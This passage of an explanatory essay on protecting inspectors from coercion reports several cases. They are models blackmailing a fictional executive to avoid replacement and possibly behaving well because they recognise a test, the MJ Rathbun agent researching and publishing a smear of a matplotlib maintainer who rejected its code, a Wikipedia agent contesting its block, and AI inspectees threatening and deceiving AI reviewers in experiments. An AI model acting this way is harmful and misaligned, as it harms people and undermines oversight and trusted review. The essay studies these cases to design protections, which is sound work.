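That model may have realised that the scenario was a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it could make any of these results misleading. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, just as an owner who knows when the vet is coming can clean the plant beforehand.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. The true rate without that recognition could be higher if the researchers suppressed only some of it, or lower if the intervention disrupted the model's judgement in other ways. The 7% rate is still well below the 22% that Anthropic measured for an early version of the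 same model, though the 22% came from a wider set of scenarios.

Awareness that a scenario is invented could also make a model look worse than it is. If the Claude 4 models took the scenario for a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, some of their blackmail may have been closer to playing a part than to pursuing a goal. That is only partly reassuring, because a real company's emails can be dramatic too, and if a model mistook them for fiction and played along, its threat would be real.

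The 2026 sabotage results don't show which effect is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, just as it can act on a pattern like "desperate" while its written reasoning seems calm.

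## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent was offering improvements to scientific software on the open internet, not in a laboratory test. Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers check the code that strangers submit and decide whether it goes into the library, so Shambaugh was the inspector, the matplotlib project was the principal, and the inspectee was an AI agent whose operator was unknown.

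### The rejection and the article

Shambaugh had noticed that a small change could make matplotlib slightly faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, he explains that writing it up and measuring the gain took longer than making the change himself would have. The project left it as a "good first issue", an easy task that helps new programmers learn how to contribute.

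MJ Rathbun submitted the change and reported that it cut the time of one operation by 36%. Shambaugh saw from MJ Rathbun's website that the account belonged to an AI agent. He closed the submission without reviewing the code because the task was meant for people. Matplotlib also requires a human to take part in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share and review code. It found that the project had accepted at least seven of his own speed improvements, one of them a gain of only 25%, and recorded this in *Two Hours of War*, a log on its blog (Rathbun, 2026). It wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and linked to it under the closed submission, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

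In the log, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", and to consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers. It later posted an apology but left the article up, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent was right that Shambaugh had rejected its work because an AI wrote it. But when it compared its change with his own improvements, it ignored that the task was meant to teach a newcomer. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected the change whoever had written it. Reviewing the code first might have avoided the quarrel, but the policy exists to spare volunteers that work.

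### The agent's instructions

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model use tools and work unattended. It had its own accounts and a virtual machine, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

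The operator told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, blog about its work, and schedule most of this itself. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

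OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and champion free speech. It also told the agent "Don't stand down" and not to let humans or AI bully it. The file prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, but said "everything else is fair game". The agent worked from public records, so it leaked nothing private, and the file left the agent to decide what counted as being an asshole.

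People usually need elaborate prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get a model to behave badly. Shambaugh found no sign of one, only a short file in plain English. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), an interview in *Actuarial Review*, he said that the agent had not gone far outside its rails. The file gave it a personality, and people with that personality often lash out online. Kutasov and colleagues similarly explained the laboratory blackmail as a model playing a character from fiction. Nobody has rerun MJ Rathbun with parts of the file removed, so it is unclear which lines mattered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) also lists the underlying model as unknown.

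### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instructions or approval. He puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that the agent was actually a human posing as an AI at 5%.

The best evidence that an agent ran the account is the account's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh compiled. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. It researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could, and the posts contained obvious fabrications. The operator's statement differs in style from the posts, with spelling mistakes and another kind of apostrophe. Shambaugh also thinks a prankster is unlikely to have made the agent apologise and attack nobody else.

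Most of this evidence makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an operator who sent one message telling the agent to retaliate, because the activity on GitHub would have looked almost the same. Shambaugh told Weiss that somebody could have been steering the agent part of the time. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but that its owner could also easily have prompted it.

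The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The six-day delay, the anonymity and the half-hearted apology also give little reason to trust the operator. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story starting to spread, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists with no connection to the agent. The agent posted a copy of its personality file that matches the operator's copy, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the same blog, so the two copies are not independent evidence.

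Shambaugh cites the novelty of the attack and an early Tsinghua University study in support of the theory that a human was posing as the agent. The study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Even if the agent acted alone, its operator may have written the combative lines in its file. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Some lines read like AI writing, while "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's mistake. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably supplied several lines and the agent changed or added others.

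Shambaugh had asked for the file's edit history, which might have settled that question. But Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, making the agent's internal structure unrecoverable. Any private messages on the machine, which would have offered the best chance of learning whether the operator had ordered the attack, were probably lost too.

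Shambaugh argues that the answer makes little difference to future victims, because agents can now attack people with or without an order. He is right that the harm is the same, but the two cases need different remedies. A law against ordering such attacks would not reach an operator who wasn't paying attention. That operator would have to be liable for neglect, which is closer to what Shambaugh proposes. He wants victims to be able to trace operators and hold them responsible, and platforms to have a duty to enforce this. To trace an operator at present, a victim would need a subpoena to get an email address from GitHub, another for the email provider, and perhaps more after that.

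In a comment on GitHub, the agent wrongly argued that its operator could do little to correct it beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have insisted on approving each post, and eventually switched the agent off.

### Retaliation without a threat

The agent published the article to retaliate against Shambaugh for a decision he had already made, and to get that decision reversed, since a maintainer can reopen a closed submission. It had not threatened him beforehand, and it had no secret to reveal, unlike the models that blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's tests. It built its case from work that Shambaugh had done in public.

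The agent could still have committed extortion by offering to delete the article in exchange for getting its code accepted, but there is no sign that it did. Its plan to appeal to the other maintainers was legitimate, much like an owner's plan to appeal against a closure order.

Whether the article was attempted coercion is harder to judge, because people are normally free to criticise a public decision. Shambaugh called the article defamatory on his blog, but by March he had told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous. He said that the false parts hadn't seriously damaged his reputation, and that a person who had suffered discrimination would be right to protest in this way. Willison takes the harsher view that the agent attacked Shambaugh's reputation to coerce him into approving its code.

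The log supports Willison's view. If the agent's only aim had been to change matplotlib's policy, it could have written about the policy. Instead, it labelled its search of Shambaugh's record "Research the target" and described what followed as a "counterattack". If the operator wrote or prompted those words, they are evidence of the operator's intentions, not the agent's.

### Why Shambaugh didn't give way

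The code stayed out of matplotlib. Shambaugh had applied a project rule, so to give in he would have had to break it publicly. This gave him some of the protection that numbered tickets give Schelling's police officer, although a maintainer can reverse a decision more easily than an officer can erase a ticket.

Shambaugh also describes himself as an unusually well-prepared target. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he didn't mistake the article for the work of an obsessive stranger who might come after him. He had removed his personal details from online data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had the time and skill to write a long public reply the same day. A month later he told Weiss that he had never been afraid and was more excited about volunteering than before.

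Much of this was luck. The agent's website identified it as an AI, and a maintainer who believed an angry human had been studying him might have reacted very differently. Nothing on GitHub stopped the agent from publishing the article or showed Shambaugh whom to complain to.

About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Readers who saw his account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to take the agent's side. This is only his impression of the comments he read, but it suggests that his quick reply mattered.

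On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written or spoken. It removed the story less than two hours later, according to the retraction notice in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6904* (2026). Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh suspects that the tool invented them because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it.

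### The price of a smear

Pressure groups have long smeared officials who displease them, but they usually needed staff or a friendly newspaper to do it. Shambaugh argues that attacks like this were once reserved for public figures because they took so much effort, and that one person with a hundred agents could now target thousands of people. His case shows that an agent can produce a personal attack quickly and with little effort. It is weaker evidence that such attacks work, since he didn't give way and says the article did him little damage.

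Making punishment easier still matters, as Schelling's formula for threats shows. In the earlier example, punishing an inspector hurts her by 4 and the inspectee by 6, and threats stop being worthwhile once about 45% of inspectors refuse to give in. If an AI agent reduces the inspectee's loss from 6 to 0.1, threats are worthwhile until about 98% refuse. A smear probably hurts an inspector less than a burned car, but even one that hurts her by only 0.5 is worth threatening until about 94% refuse. Inspectors who refuse to give in then do very little to protect their colleagues.

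The calculation assumes that inspectors believe the threat and that each smear does some harm. If smears become common, readers may stop believing them, which would weaken the threat. But readers who learn to ignore accusations from unknown authors will also ignore some honest whistleblowers.

Other AI agents may also read the article, and Shambaugh worried that it could mislead them, according to the AI Incident Database. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, might find the article and repeat its claims without checking them. *Agents of Chaos*, which describes eleven case studies of attempts to make AI agents fail, found that agents shared libellous claims with each other, among other problems.

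### The Wikipedia agent

By the end of March 2026, another agent had publicly criticized people who stopped its work. TomWikiAssist, or Tom, had been writing Wikipedia articles on subjects such as AI safety when editors blocked it. On its own discussion page, Tom then made what The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes as effectively a formal complaint about an editor. It called the word "clanker" a slur and argued that using a "kill switch" on it was harassment. The block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. Wikipedia then stopped it from editing the discussion page as well.

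After Wikipedia blocked it, Tom wrote about the dispute on a blog. In one post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its subjects. But IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that Tom, in its posts, accepted the block as fair and objected mainly to how editors had treated it.

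This was milder than MJ Rathbun's attack. An organisation should want a contributor with a grievance to use its complaints procedure, and the editors could reject the complaint. But answering complaints takes volunteers' time, and an agent can write them far faster than people can consider them. Wikipedia could end the argument on its own pages by withdrawing Tom's access, but it had no control over the blog.

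Tom also claimed that asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private individual. The operator may have had a fair claim to privacy, but if editors had accepted the argument, they would have had nobody to hold responsible for what the agent did.

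## AI reviewers threatened by other AI agents

AI models now review the work of other AI models. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model under review threatens its reviewer. They say nobody had previously tested coercion between AI agents separately from other kinds of influence.

### A flawed request

The researchers invented three workplaces. In one, an agent asks an automated privacy officer to approve a new software feature that breaks data protection rules. In another, the agent submits computer code with a subtle flaw. In the third, it submits a scientific paper that claims to follow the study's registered plan but departs from it. In each, the reviewer has a written policy or plan to check the request against, and good grounds to refuse.

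Six models played the inspectee and three played the reviewer, and the two agents could exchange up to eight messages. In the comparison runs, the inspectee presented its request neutrally and accepted the decision. In the other runs, the researchers told it to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion.

For the coercion runs, the researchers gave the inspectee ways to damage the reviewer's record or standing, or to put a named person's career at risk. In the scientific workplace, that person was a young researcher whose tenure depended on the paper. The system alerted the reviewer when the inspectee filed a complaint, which showed the reviewer that the inspectee could act on its threats.

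### How much coercion raised approval

Reviewers approved about 8% of the flawed requests in the comparison runs and 14% when the inspectee was told to coerce them. Smith and colleagues estimated the increase at 5.7 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and scenarios. The increase was 15.0 points when they counted only runs in which the inspectee made a threat and broke no other instructions.

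| Type of review | Coercion, all runs | Coercion, selected runs | Deception, all runs | Deception, selected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.7 | +0.5 | +36.9 | +44.1 |
| Code | +13.9 | +30.2 | +31.4 | +35.4 |
| Research methods | +8.6 | +30.6 | +13.6 | +12.1 |
| All three | +5.7 | +15.0 | +31.2 | +35.5 |

The figures are changes in the approval rate, in percentage points. Neither coercion figure for privacy review differs detectably from zero.

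The 5.7-point estimate includes agents that were told to coerce the reviewer but refused or never did, so it measures the effect of giving the order. The 15.0-point estimate excludes those agents, as well as runs in which the inspectee lied or offered to change its request, since either might have won approval without a threat. This selection kept only a fifth of the coercion runs but nine-tenths of the comparison runs, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

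Another calculation avoids the problem by using every run. The order to coerce raised approval by 5.9 points in the full data and led to a threat in about 62% of runs. If the threats caused the whole increase, the average gain from making one was

5.9 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 9.5 points.

Even the estimate that threats raised approvals by 9.5 points is probably too high, because the coercing agents had more chances to win approval. A comparison run ended with the reviewer's first decision, whereas a coercion run continued after a rejection, and the reviewer could reverse it. At the reviewer's first reply, approvals were only 0.7 points higher in the coercion runs than in the comparison runs. Approval also rose by about 6 points in coercion runs where the inspectee never made a threat. Allowing for that increase lowers the estimate for threats to about 6 points.

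### Were the threats responsible?

The remaining 6 points are hard to attribute to threats because the inspectees nearly always argued their case as well. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the inspectee had also given arguments. The inspectee made at least one false claim in 42% of the coercion runs, although its instructions forbade inventing facts.

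Agents that made threats won approval in 943 of roughly 6,600 runs (14%), about the same rate as agents that had the same orders but made no threat. The two groups contain different models, so this doesn't prove that threats were useless, but it is some evidence that they weren't powerful.

Reviewers wrote 71 sentences about the threats or the costs in their approval messages, but never gave either as a reason to approve. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both in almost every such rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in 60% and said it had no bearing in 53%.

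Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the approvals. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewer. Or the threats may have mattered, and the arguments gave the reviewer a way to yield without appearing to back down, which people and governments sometimes want.

Agents ordered to persuade raised approval by 18.9 points, more than three times as much as agents ordered to coerce. This counts against the second explanation, under which threats combined with arguments should work better than arguments alone. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that uses its few messages for threats has less room to argue. Still, coercion and persuasion both worked best in code review, where the policy expressly required reviewers to disregard business pressure, and coercion failed in privacy review, where the reviewer had more discretion. A threat should work better on an inspector with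 discretion, so the pattern favours the first explanation, although the three workplaces differed in many other ways.

The reviewers may have been influenced by threats they didn't mention. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), eight models played an auditor estimating one of a client's reserves. A colleague, an outside reviewer or the client's finance chief then called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. Many models changed their figures, particularly when the partner in charge objected. But they usually justified the new figure from the case materials, and mentioned the objector in only a minority of cases. A reviewer could likewise yield to a threat and write an approval that discusses only the code.

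Smith and colleagues put their follow-up questions to the inspectees, not the reviewers. Asking the reviewers directly might reveal more. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked models that had yielded to an insistent user whether the user's message had changed their answer. Most said it had, but one small model, Ministral 8B, denied it in 30.5% of the cases where it had abandoned a correct answer.

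The researchers came closest to isolating the effect of threats in a separate experiment, in which two AI assistants of equal rank negotiated the time of a meeting. They forbade the coercing assistant to compromise or argue its case. It got the time it wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% in ordinary negotiations, but 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting. Stubbornness seems to explain its successes better than threats do, because assistants that held out without making threats did at least as well on average.

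### Why deception worked better

Orders to deceive raised approval by 31.2 points, over five times as much as orders to coerce. The gap is narrower among the selected runs, at 35.5 points for deception and 15.0 for coercion, but the 15.0 figure overstates the effect of threats.

A likely reason is that a reviewer's policy requires it to decide on the facts. It can dismiss a threat as irrelevant, but a false statement about the code looks like something it should consider. In privacy review, reviewers approved 48% of requests when the inspectee had made a false claim and 16% when it hadn't. In code review the rates were 48% and 44%, but that small difference is misleading because the researchers counted a claim as false only if the documents contradicted it. They read 30 code approvals from runs without such a claim and found that in 24 the reviewer had played down the flaw at least partly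 because of statements about the company's systems that no document covered.

Basta and colleagues found something similar when a user disputed a model's answers to exam-style questions. Five of seven models were more likely to give way when the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult. More forceful wording had that effect on only one model, and it made two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

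The models in Wang's experiment also coped well with pressure from the party they were auditing. When the finance chief asked for a lower reserve without giving evidence, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. Supporting documents had a much larger effect. In ten of the twelve configurations tested, having the documents from the start moved the estimate 20% to 70% of the way towards management's figure. An auditor should respond to genuine documents this way, but the result suggests that an inspectee would gain more by forging documents than by making threats.

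### Which models made threats

Four of the six models usually obeyed the order to coerce, and the two Claude models almost never did.

| Inspectee | Refused the order | Made a threat | Took a step that could harm a named person | Won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | under 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | under 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 100% | 65% | 13% |
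| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 71% | 24% | 19% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1% | 100% | 91% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1% | 98% | 64% | 18% |

Opus 4.6 was as successful as Kimi K2.6 without threatening anyone. Each Claude model took some step against the reviewer in about a quarter of its runs, but nearly always the step was to record that the code review was holding up a release. Smith and colleagues consider this routine and at most ambiguously coercive.

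The AI model that counted the refusals seems to have overcounted them. Human raters who checked a sample confirmed only 43% of the refusals it flagged, although they agreed with it 82% of the time about whether an agent had made a threat.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between developers, but their models had not been told to do wrong, and neither had the models that blackmailed a fictional executive. The figures here measure how readily a model will threaten a reviewer when told to, which matters most if the inspected agent's human operator is the one who wants the approval.

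### An inspectee with unusual power

The researchers deliberately gave the inspected agent more leverage than it would have in a sensible organisation. It could file damaging records against its reviewer without anyone's permission, and the records always took effect. Smith and colleagues say this is not especially realistic where the stakes are high. Their experiment tests whether an agent can use leverage it already has, not whether it could obtain any.

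The reviewers may also have been easier to influence than those a company would choose for important decisions. Two of the three were small models, and all three worked without the step-by-step reasoning that the inspectees had. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, however. In Wang's experiment, the small model Gemma 4 31B moved further under the partner's pressure with reasoning on than off.

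The researchers also did not control for evaluation awareness, which could have made the inspectees more or less willing to make threats. The results for research methods come from a single paper, so the 30.6-point figure in particular is weak evidence about scientific review in general.

### What an AI inspector can lose

Smith and colleagues argue that an AI model can be open to coercion because it depends on its tools, tries to complete its task and may have a performance record to protect. Unlike a meat inspector, who can lose her car, her job or her life, the model has no body or savings, and it may not experience harm at all.

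The original plan was to let the inspectee take away the reviewer's tools or limit how often it could use them. Experts in privacy compliance and product management said that real organisations keep such permissions separate, so one employee can't switch off another's access. They suggested deadlines, appeals to senior managers and attacks on the reviewer's reputation as more realistic forms of pressure. A company that let an inspectee control its reviewer's tools would repeat the Senate committee's mistake of working on the CIA's network.

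Replacement is a more plausible threat. Some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, so a reviewer with the same tendency might soften a finding to avoid it. But retaliation is little threat to a reviewer that handles one case and keeps no memory of it, since it won't be there to suffer the consequences. A memory and a continuing record might improve the reviewer's work, but would also give an inspectee something to threaten.

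In Wang's experiment, the models revised their estimates less when the partner hinted at a promotion, or the finance chief at a job with the client, than when there was no such hint. Their responses described the offer as a threat to their independence. These offers were bribes rather than threats, and a model can't take a job as a controller. A threat to dismiss the model might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

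An inspectee can also threaten people the reviewer might care about. Developers train models to avoid harming people, so threatening a person could work better than threatening the model itself. The reviewers mostly decided on the merits even when a named person stood to suffer, as a principal should want. But the person can still be hurt. In 65% of the runs with a threat, the inspectee took a step that raised the risk to someone's career, and a firm refusal by the reviewer did not undo it.

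An agent under review may get further by pressuring the people who run the reviewer than by threatening the reviewer itself. If the agent keeps complaining that reviews are slow and releases are late, a manager may replace the reviewer with a more lenient model, even if the reviewer has ignored every threat. Arthur Andersen similarly took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

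## How the cases compare, and which designs protect inspectors

The eight cases differ in what the inspector could lose, what the inspected party wanted, and who was willing to defend the inspector. AI reviewers had little to lose from a threat, while Colombia's judges could be killed.

| Case | Leverage | Demand | Did the inspector give way? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian judges and mayors | Murder, combined with bribes | Drop cases, end extradition, resign | Almost half the threatened mayors did; for judges nobody knows | Bodyguards, and later anonymity for some judges |
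| Garment workers in Bangladesh | A supervisor's power over their working lives | Silence, usually unspoken | Many apparently did, since garbling drew out more reports | None before the survey |
| Company auditors and AI evaluators | Fees, access, seizure of papers | A clean or milder report | Longtop's auditor resigned instead; no known case among AI evaluators | Law for auditors, negotiated terms for evaluators |
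| Senate staff investigating the CIA | Control of the network, a criminal referral | None stated | No, though some may have left things out | Senators' immunity, a committee vote, publicity |
| Weapons inspectors | Detention, calls for execution, loss of access | Leave papers behind, accept fewer inspections | Not in Iraq; in Iran they lost access | Treaty immunity, other governments |
| Executive in Anthropic's tests | Proof of an affair | Cancel the model's replacement | The tests didn't measure this | None |
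| Scott Shambaugh | A public attack on his reputation | Accept the code, by implication | No | A project rule and his own preparation |
| AI reviewers | Complaints, harm to a named person's career | Approve a flawed request | Rarely, if at all, because of the threat | A written policy |

Readers can't use the fourth column to rank the protections, because people mostly hear about threats that failed. Shambaugh and the Senate committee are in the table partly because they held out, and nobody knows how many maintainers or auditors quietly gave way.

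The cases show that courage matters only when the harm falls on the inspector. It could help a judge defy a cartel, but it can't give a weapons inspector access that Iran has denied. Many of those inspected never made an explicit demand. The FARC and Longtop spelled out what they wanted, but the CIA never offered to withdraw its referral in return for a softer study, and a factory supervisor may not need to say anything. A law that punishes only explicit threats would miss much of the pressure in the table.

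### Anonymity and rotation

Colombia hid its judges' identities, which made the judges harder to hold to account. Rotation leaves an inspector's name public but gives the inspectee less time to learn where she lives and what she fears. Schelling gives the example of the Detroit race riot of 1943, which state troops quelled after the local police had failed. Local officers have to go on living among the rioters, so a mob can threaten them without saying anything, whereas troops from elsewhere will soon leave.

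However, rotation also helps an inspectee with a reputation for violence. When a meat plant gets a new vet, the owner still has that reputation, but the vet has none for standing firm. She also knows less about the plant than her predecessor did, so she will miss things.

Drawing names by lot on the morning of the inspection may work better. If any of 20 vets could turn up, an owner who wants to prepare his threat has to approach all of them. Suppose each has only a 5% chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one does is

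1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

He can still threaten the vet who arrives, but he will have had no time to find out anything about her.

### Guards, money and secrets

Guards reduce the risk of violence, but they are expensive (one Colombian judge had 18) and can't stop a lawsuit or a smear. Secure funding protects inspectors against commercial pressure. An agency could charge the whole industry a levy and assign the inspectors itself, so that no company could punish its inspector by withholding her fee. Companies would then pressure whoever sets the levy, but that is probably an improvement, because outsiders can notice lobbying over a levy more easily than private pressure on an auditor.

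An inspector can weaken a blackmailer by telling her agency the secret first, but she will say nothing unless the agency promises not to dismiss her for it. The agency then holds a file of its inspectors' secrets, which is worth stealing and gives the agency some leverage over them. Agencies should therefore ask only about things that an inspectee could plausibly use against an inspector.

### The secret ballot

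Anyone can find and threaten a voter, but a secret ballot makes voters hard to coerce because they can't prove how they voted. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory, so that the voter loses both the power to sell his vote and "his power to be intimidated". If voters were allowed to show their ballots, a gang could order them to do so and treat any refusal as a vote against it. When they can't show their ballots, the gang can't tell who obeyed, so any punishment would be unrelated to the vote.

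Designers of electronic voting have made this idea more precise. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* defines receipt-freeness as a guarantee that the voter gets nothing she could use to prove her vote to a coercer. Coercion-resistance is a stronger guarantee that she can always vote as she wishes while appearing to do everything the coercer demands, even if he is in contact with her throughout. An inspector who works on the inspectee's network, as the Senate's staff did, would need coercion-resistance.

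According to research cited in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, secret ballots have not ended vote buying. A voter who doubts that her ballot is secret may still vote as she is told, and an inspector with similar doubts about secrecy might also comply.

A secret ballot also protects three inspectors much less than it protects a million voters. If all three vote to close a plant and the count becomes public, the owner knows how each of them voted. Announcing only the result hides more about how they voted, but the owner can still threaten to punish all three if the plant closes.

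John Stuart Mill objected to the secret ballot in *Considerations on Representative Government* because he thought any power over other people is a trust, not a right. His argument applies more strongly to inspectors, who certainly act for somebody else. The body they act for can keep some accountability by looking at the individual votes itself and publishing only the result, as long as nobody leaks the votes.

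### Fixed consequences

Garbling makes it harder to learn what an inspector reported, but it also means investigating some innocent people. A principal can instead leave the inspector with less to decide. Suppose a bacterial count above a fixed limit closes a plant automatically. Once the laboratory has the sample, the owner has no reason to threaten the vet, because the vet can't reopen the plant.

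A plant owner may threaten the person who takes the sample, or put pressure on the officials who set the limit. Pressuring the officials would gain him more, since one change to the limit would help him at every future inspection. But they can decide in public, with consumers and rival companies watching, and they don't have to visit his plant alone. A fixed limit has a drawback, though: it will close some safe plants and spare some dangerous ones that an experienced vet would have recognised.

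How a law treats missing information matters just as much. A plant's owner gains by keeping the vet out if the plant stays open until somebody shows it is unsafe, but loses if its licence lapses without a recent certificate. A law that required an outside evaluation before the release of an AI model would work like the lapsing licence, because a developer that shut out its evaluators would delay its own product.

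The evaluators could then delay a product, and might abuse that power. An automatic penalty for refusing access can also fall on those with a good reason to refuse, such as a country whose inspected sites have just been bombed.

### Penalties for threats

Many laws punish violence more heavily than the threat of it. This is fair to the victim but does less to stop coercion, because an inspectee whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out.

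In the earlier example based on Schelling's formula, a threat was worth 0.45 to the owner, one inspector in four would not give way, and carrying out the punishment cost him 6. If the law doubles that cost to 12, the threat is still worth

1 − 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 12 = 0.15.

Suppose the law instead imposes a penalty of 6 for making the threat, and one threat in ten comes to light, whether or not it succeeds. The expected penalty of 0.6 lowers the threat's value from the original 0.45 to −0.15, so the owner does better to say nothing. The second law works better here because it also applies to threats that succeed. It depends entirely on inspectors reporting threats, and it does little about hints that a court couldn't recognise as threats.

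### Commitments not to yield

A principal can also punish the inspector for giving in. According to Schelling, England once treated buying off the pirates on its coast as a serious offence. Such a rule gives pirates little reason to demand money, because their victims are afraid to pay, though it looks cruel to the victims.

In the same example, the owner had to threaten punishment with a probability above one in five to silence an inspector. If she expects a penalty of 1 for filing a false report, he needs a probability above two in five. If she expects a penalty of 4, equal to the most harm he can do to her, no threat will silence her.

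Few agencies would want to penalize frightened inspectors like this. The rule also creates a strong reason for an inspector who has given in once to hide it, and the owner can then blackmail her by threatening to reveal it. Waiving the penalty for anyone who reports the threat within a few days would remove most of that problem.

An agency can make a gentler commitment by announcing that no single inspector may withdraw a finding. Those it inspects have to know this beforehand because, as Schelling warns, someone who wrongly thinks his threat can work may make it and then feel obliged to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off.

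### Reporting a threat

An inspector needs to be able to report a threat to someone the inspectee doesn't control, such as an office outside her own chain of command. The principal also has to treat the threat as a violation in itself, as the SEC's rule on auditors does. Otherwise she gains nothing by reporting a threat from a plant that turns out to have no violations.

Automatic punishment would be risky, though. Suppose owners make threats in 20 of 1,000 inspections and vets report half of them. If vets also make a false or mistaken report in 1% of the other 980, about half of all the reports will be wrong. Closing every plant named in a report would hurt about as many innocent owners as guilty ones. If a different vet repeated the inspection instead, an innocent owner would only have to go through a second visit, and a guilty one would lose whatever he had gained from the threat.

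Keeping the inspectee away from the inspector also helps. Schelling notes that a witness in custody is hard to frighten into lying because nobody can tell him what to say. Courts sometimes isolate juries for the same reason. But an inspector usually has to talk to the people she inspects, and an innocent inspectee may have something important to explain.

### Are committees safer?

Three inspectors might seem harder to corrupt than one. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that they can be cheaper to bribe.

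In his example, three neighbours vote on selling their shared green space to a developer, and each would lose 4 from the sale. A single owner would want more than 4 to agree. But the developer can promise each neighbour 5 if she votes yes together with exactly one other neighbour, and nothing otherwise. If the other two agree with each other, her vote changes nothing. If they split, voting yes gains her 5 and loses her 4. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote decides the outcome and the developer pays nothing.

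Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, apparently exploited something similar. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury.

The trick works only if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes, which Dal Bó (2007) calls a key condition. If he sees only the result, he has to compensate two of the three neighbours, which costs just over 8. If the sale needs all three votes, every yes vote is decisive, so he has to compensate all three neighbours.

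Dal Bó also considers letting the neighbours change the voting rule in a secret vote before they decide on the sale. They would then switch to unanimity rather than let the developer buy their votes for nothing. If any one of them could force the switch, the developer would have to pay at least 12, the total cost of the sale to them. But any one of them could then block a good sale.

The model rules out negative payments, so the result doesn't automatically apply to threats. An inspectee pays nothing when a threat succeeds, even against a single inspector, so a committee can't lower that payment. But a committee can reduce how much harm the inspectee has to threaten, as a similar example shows.

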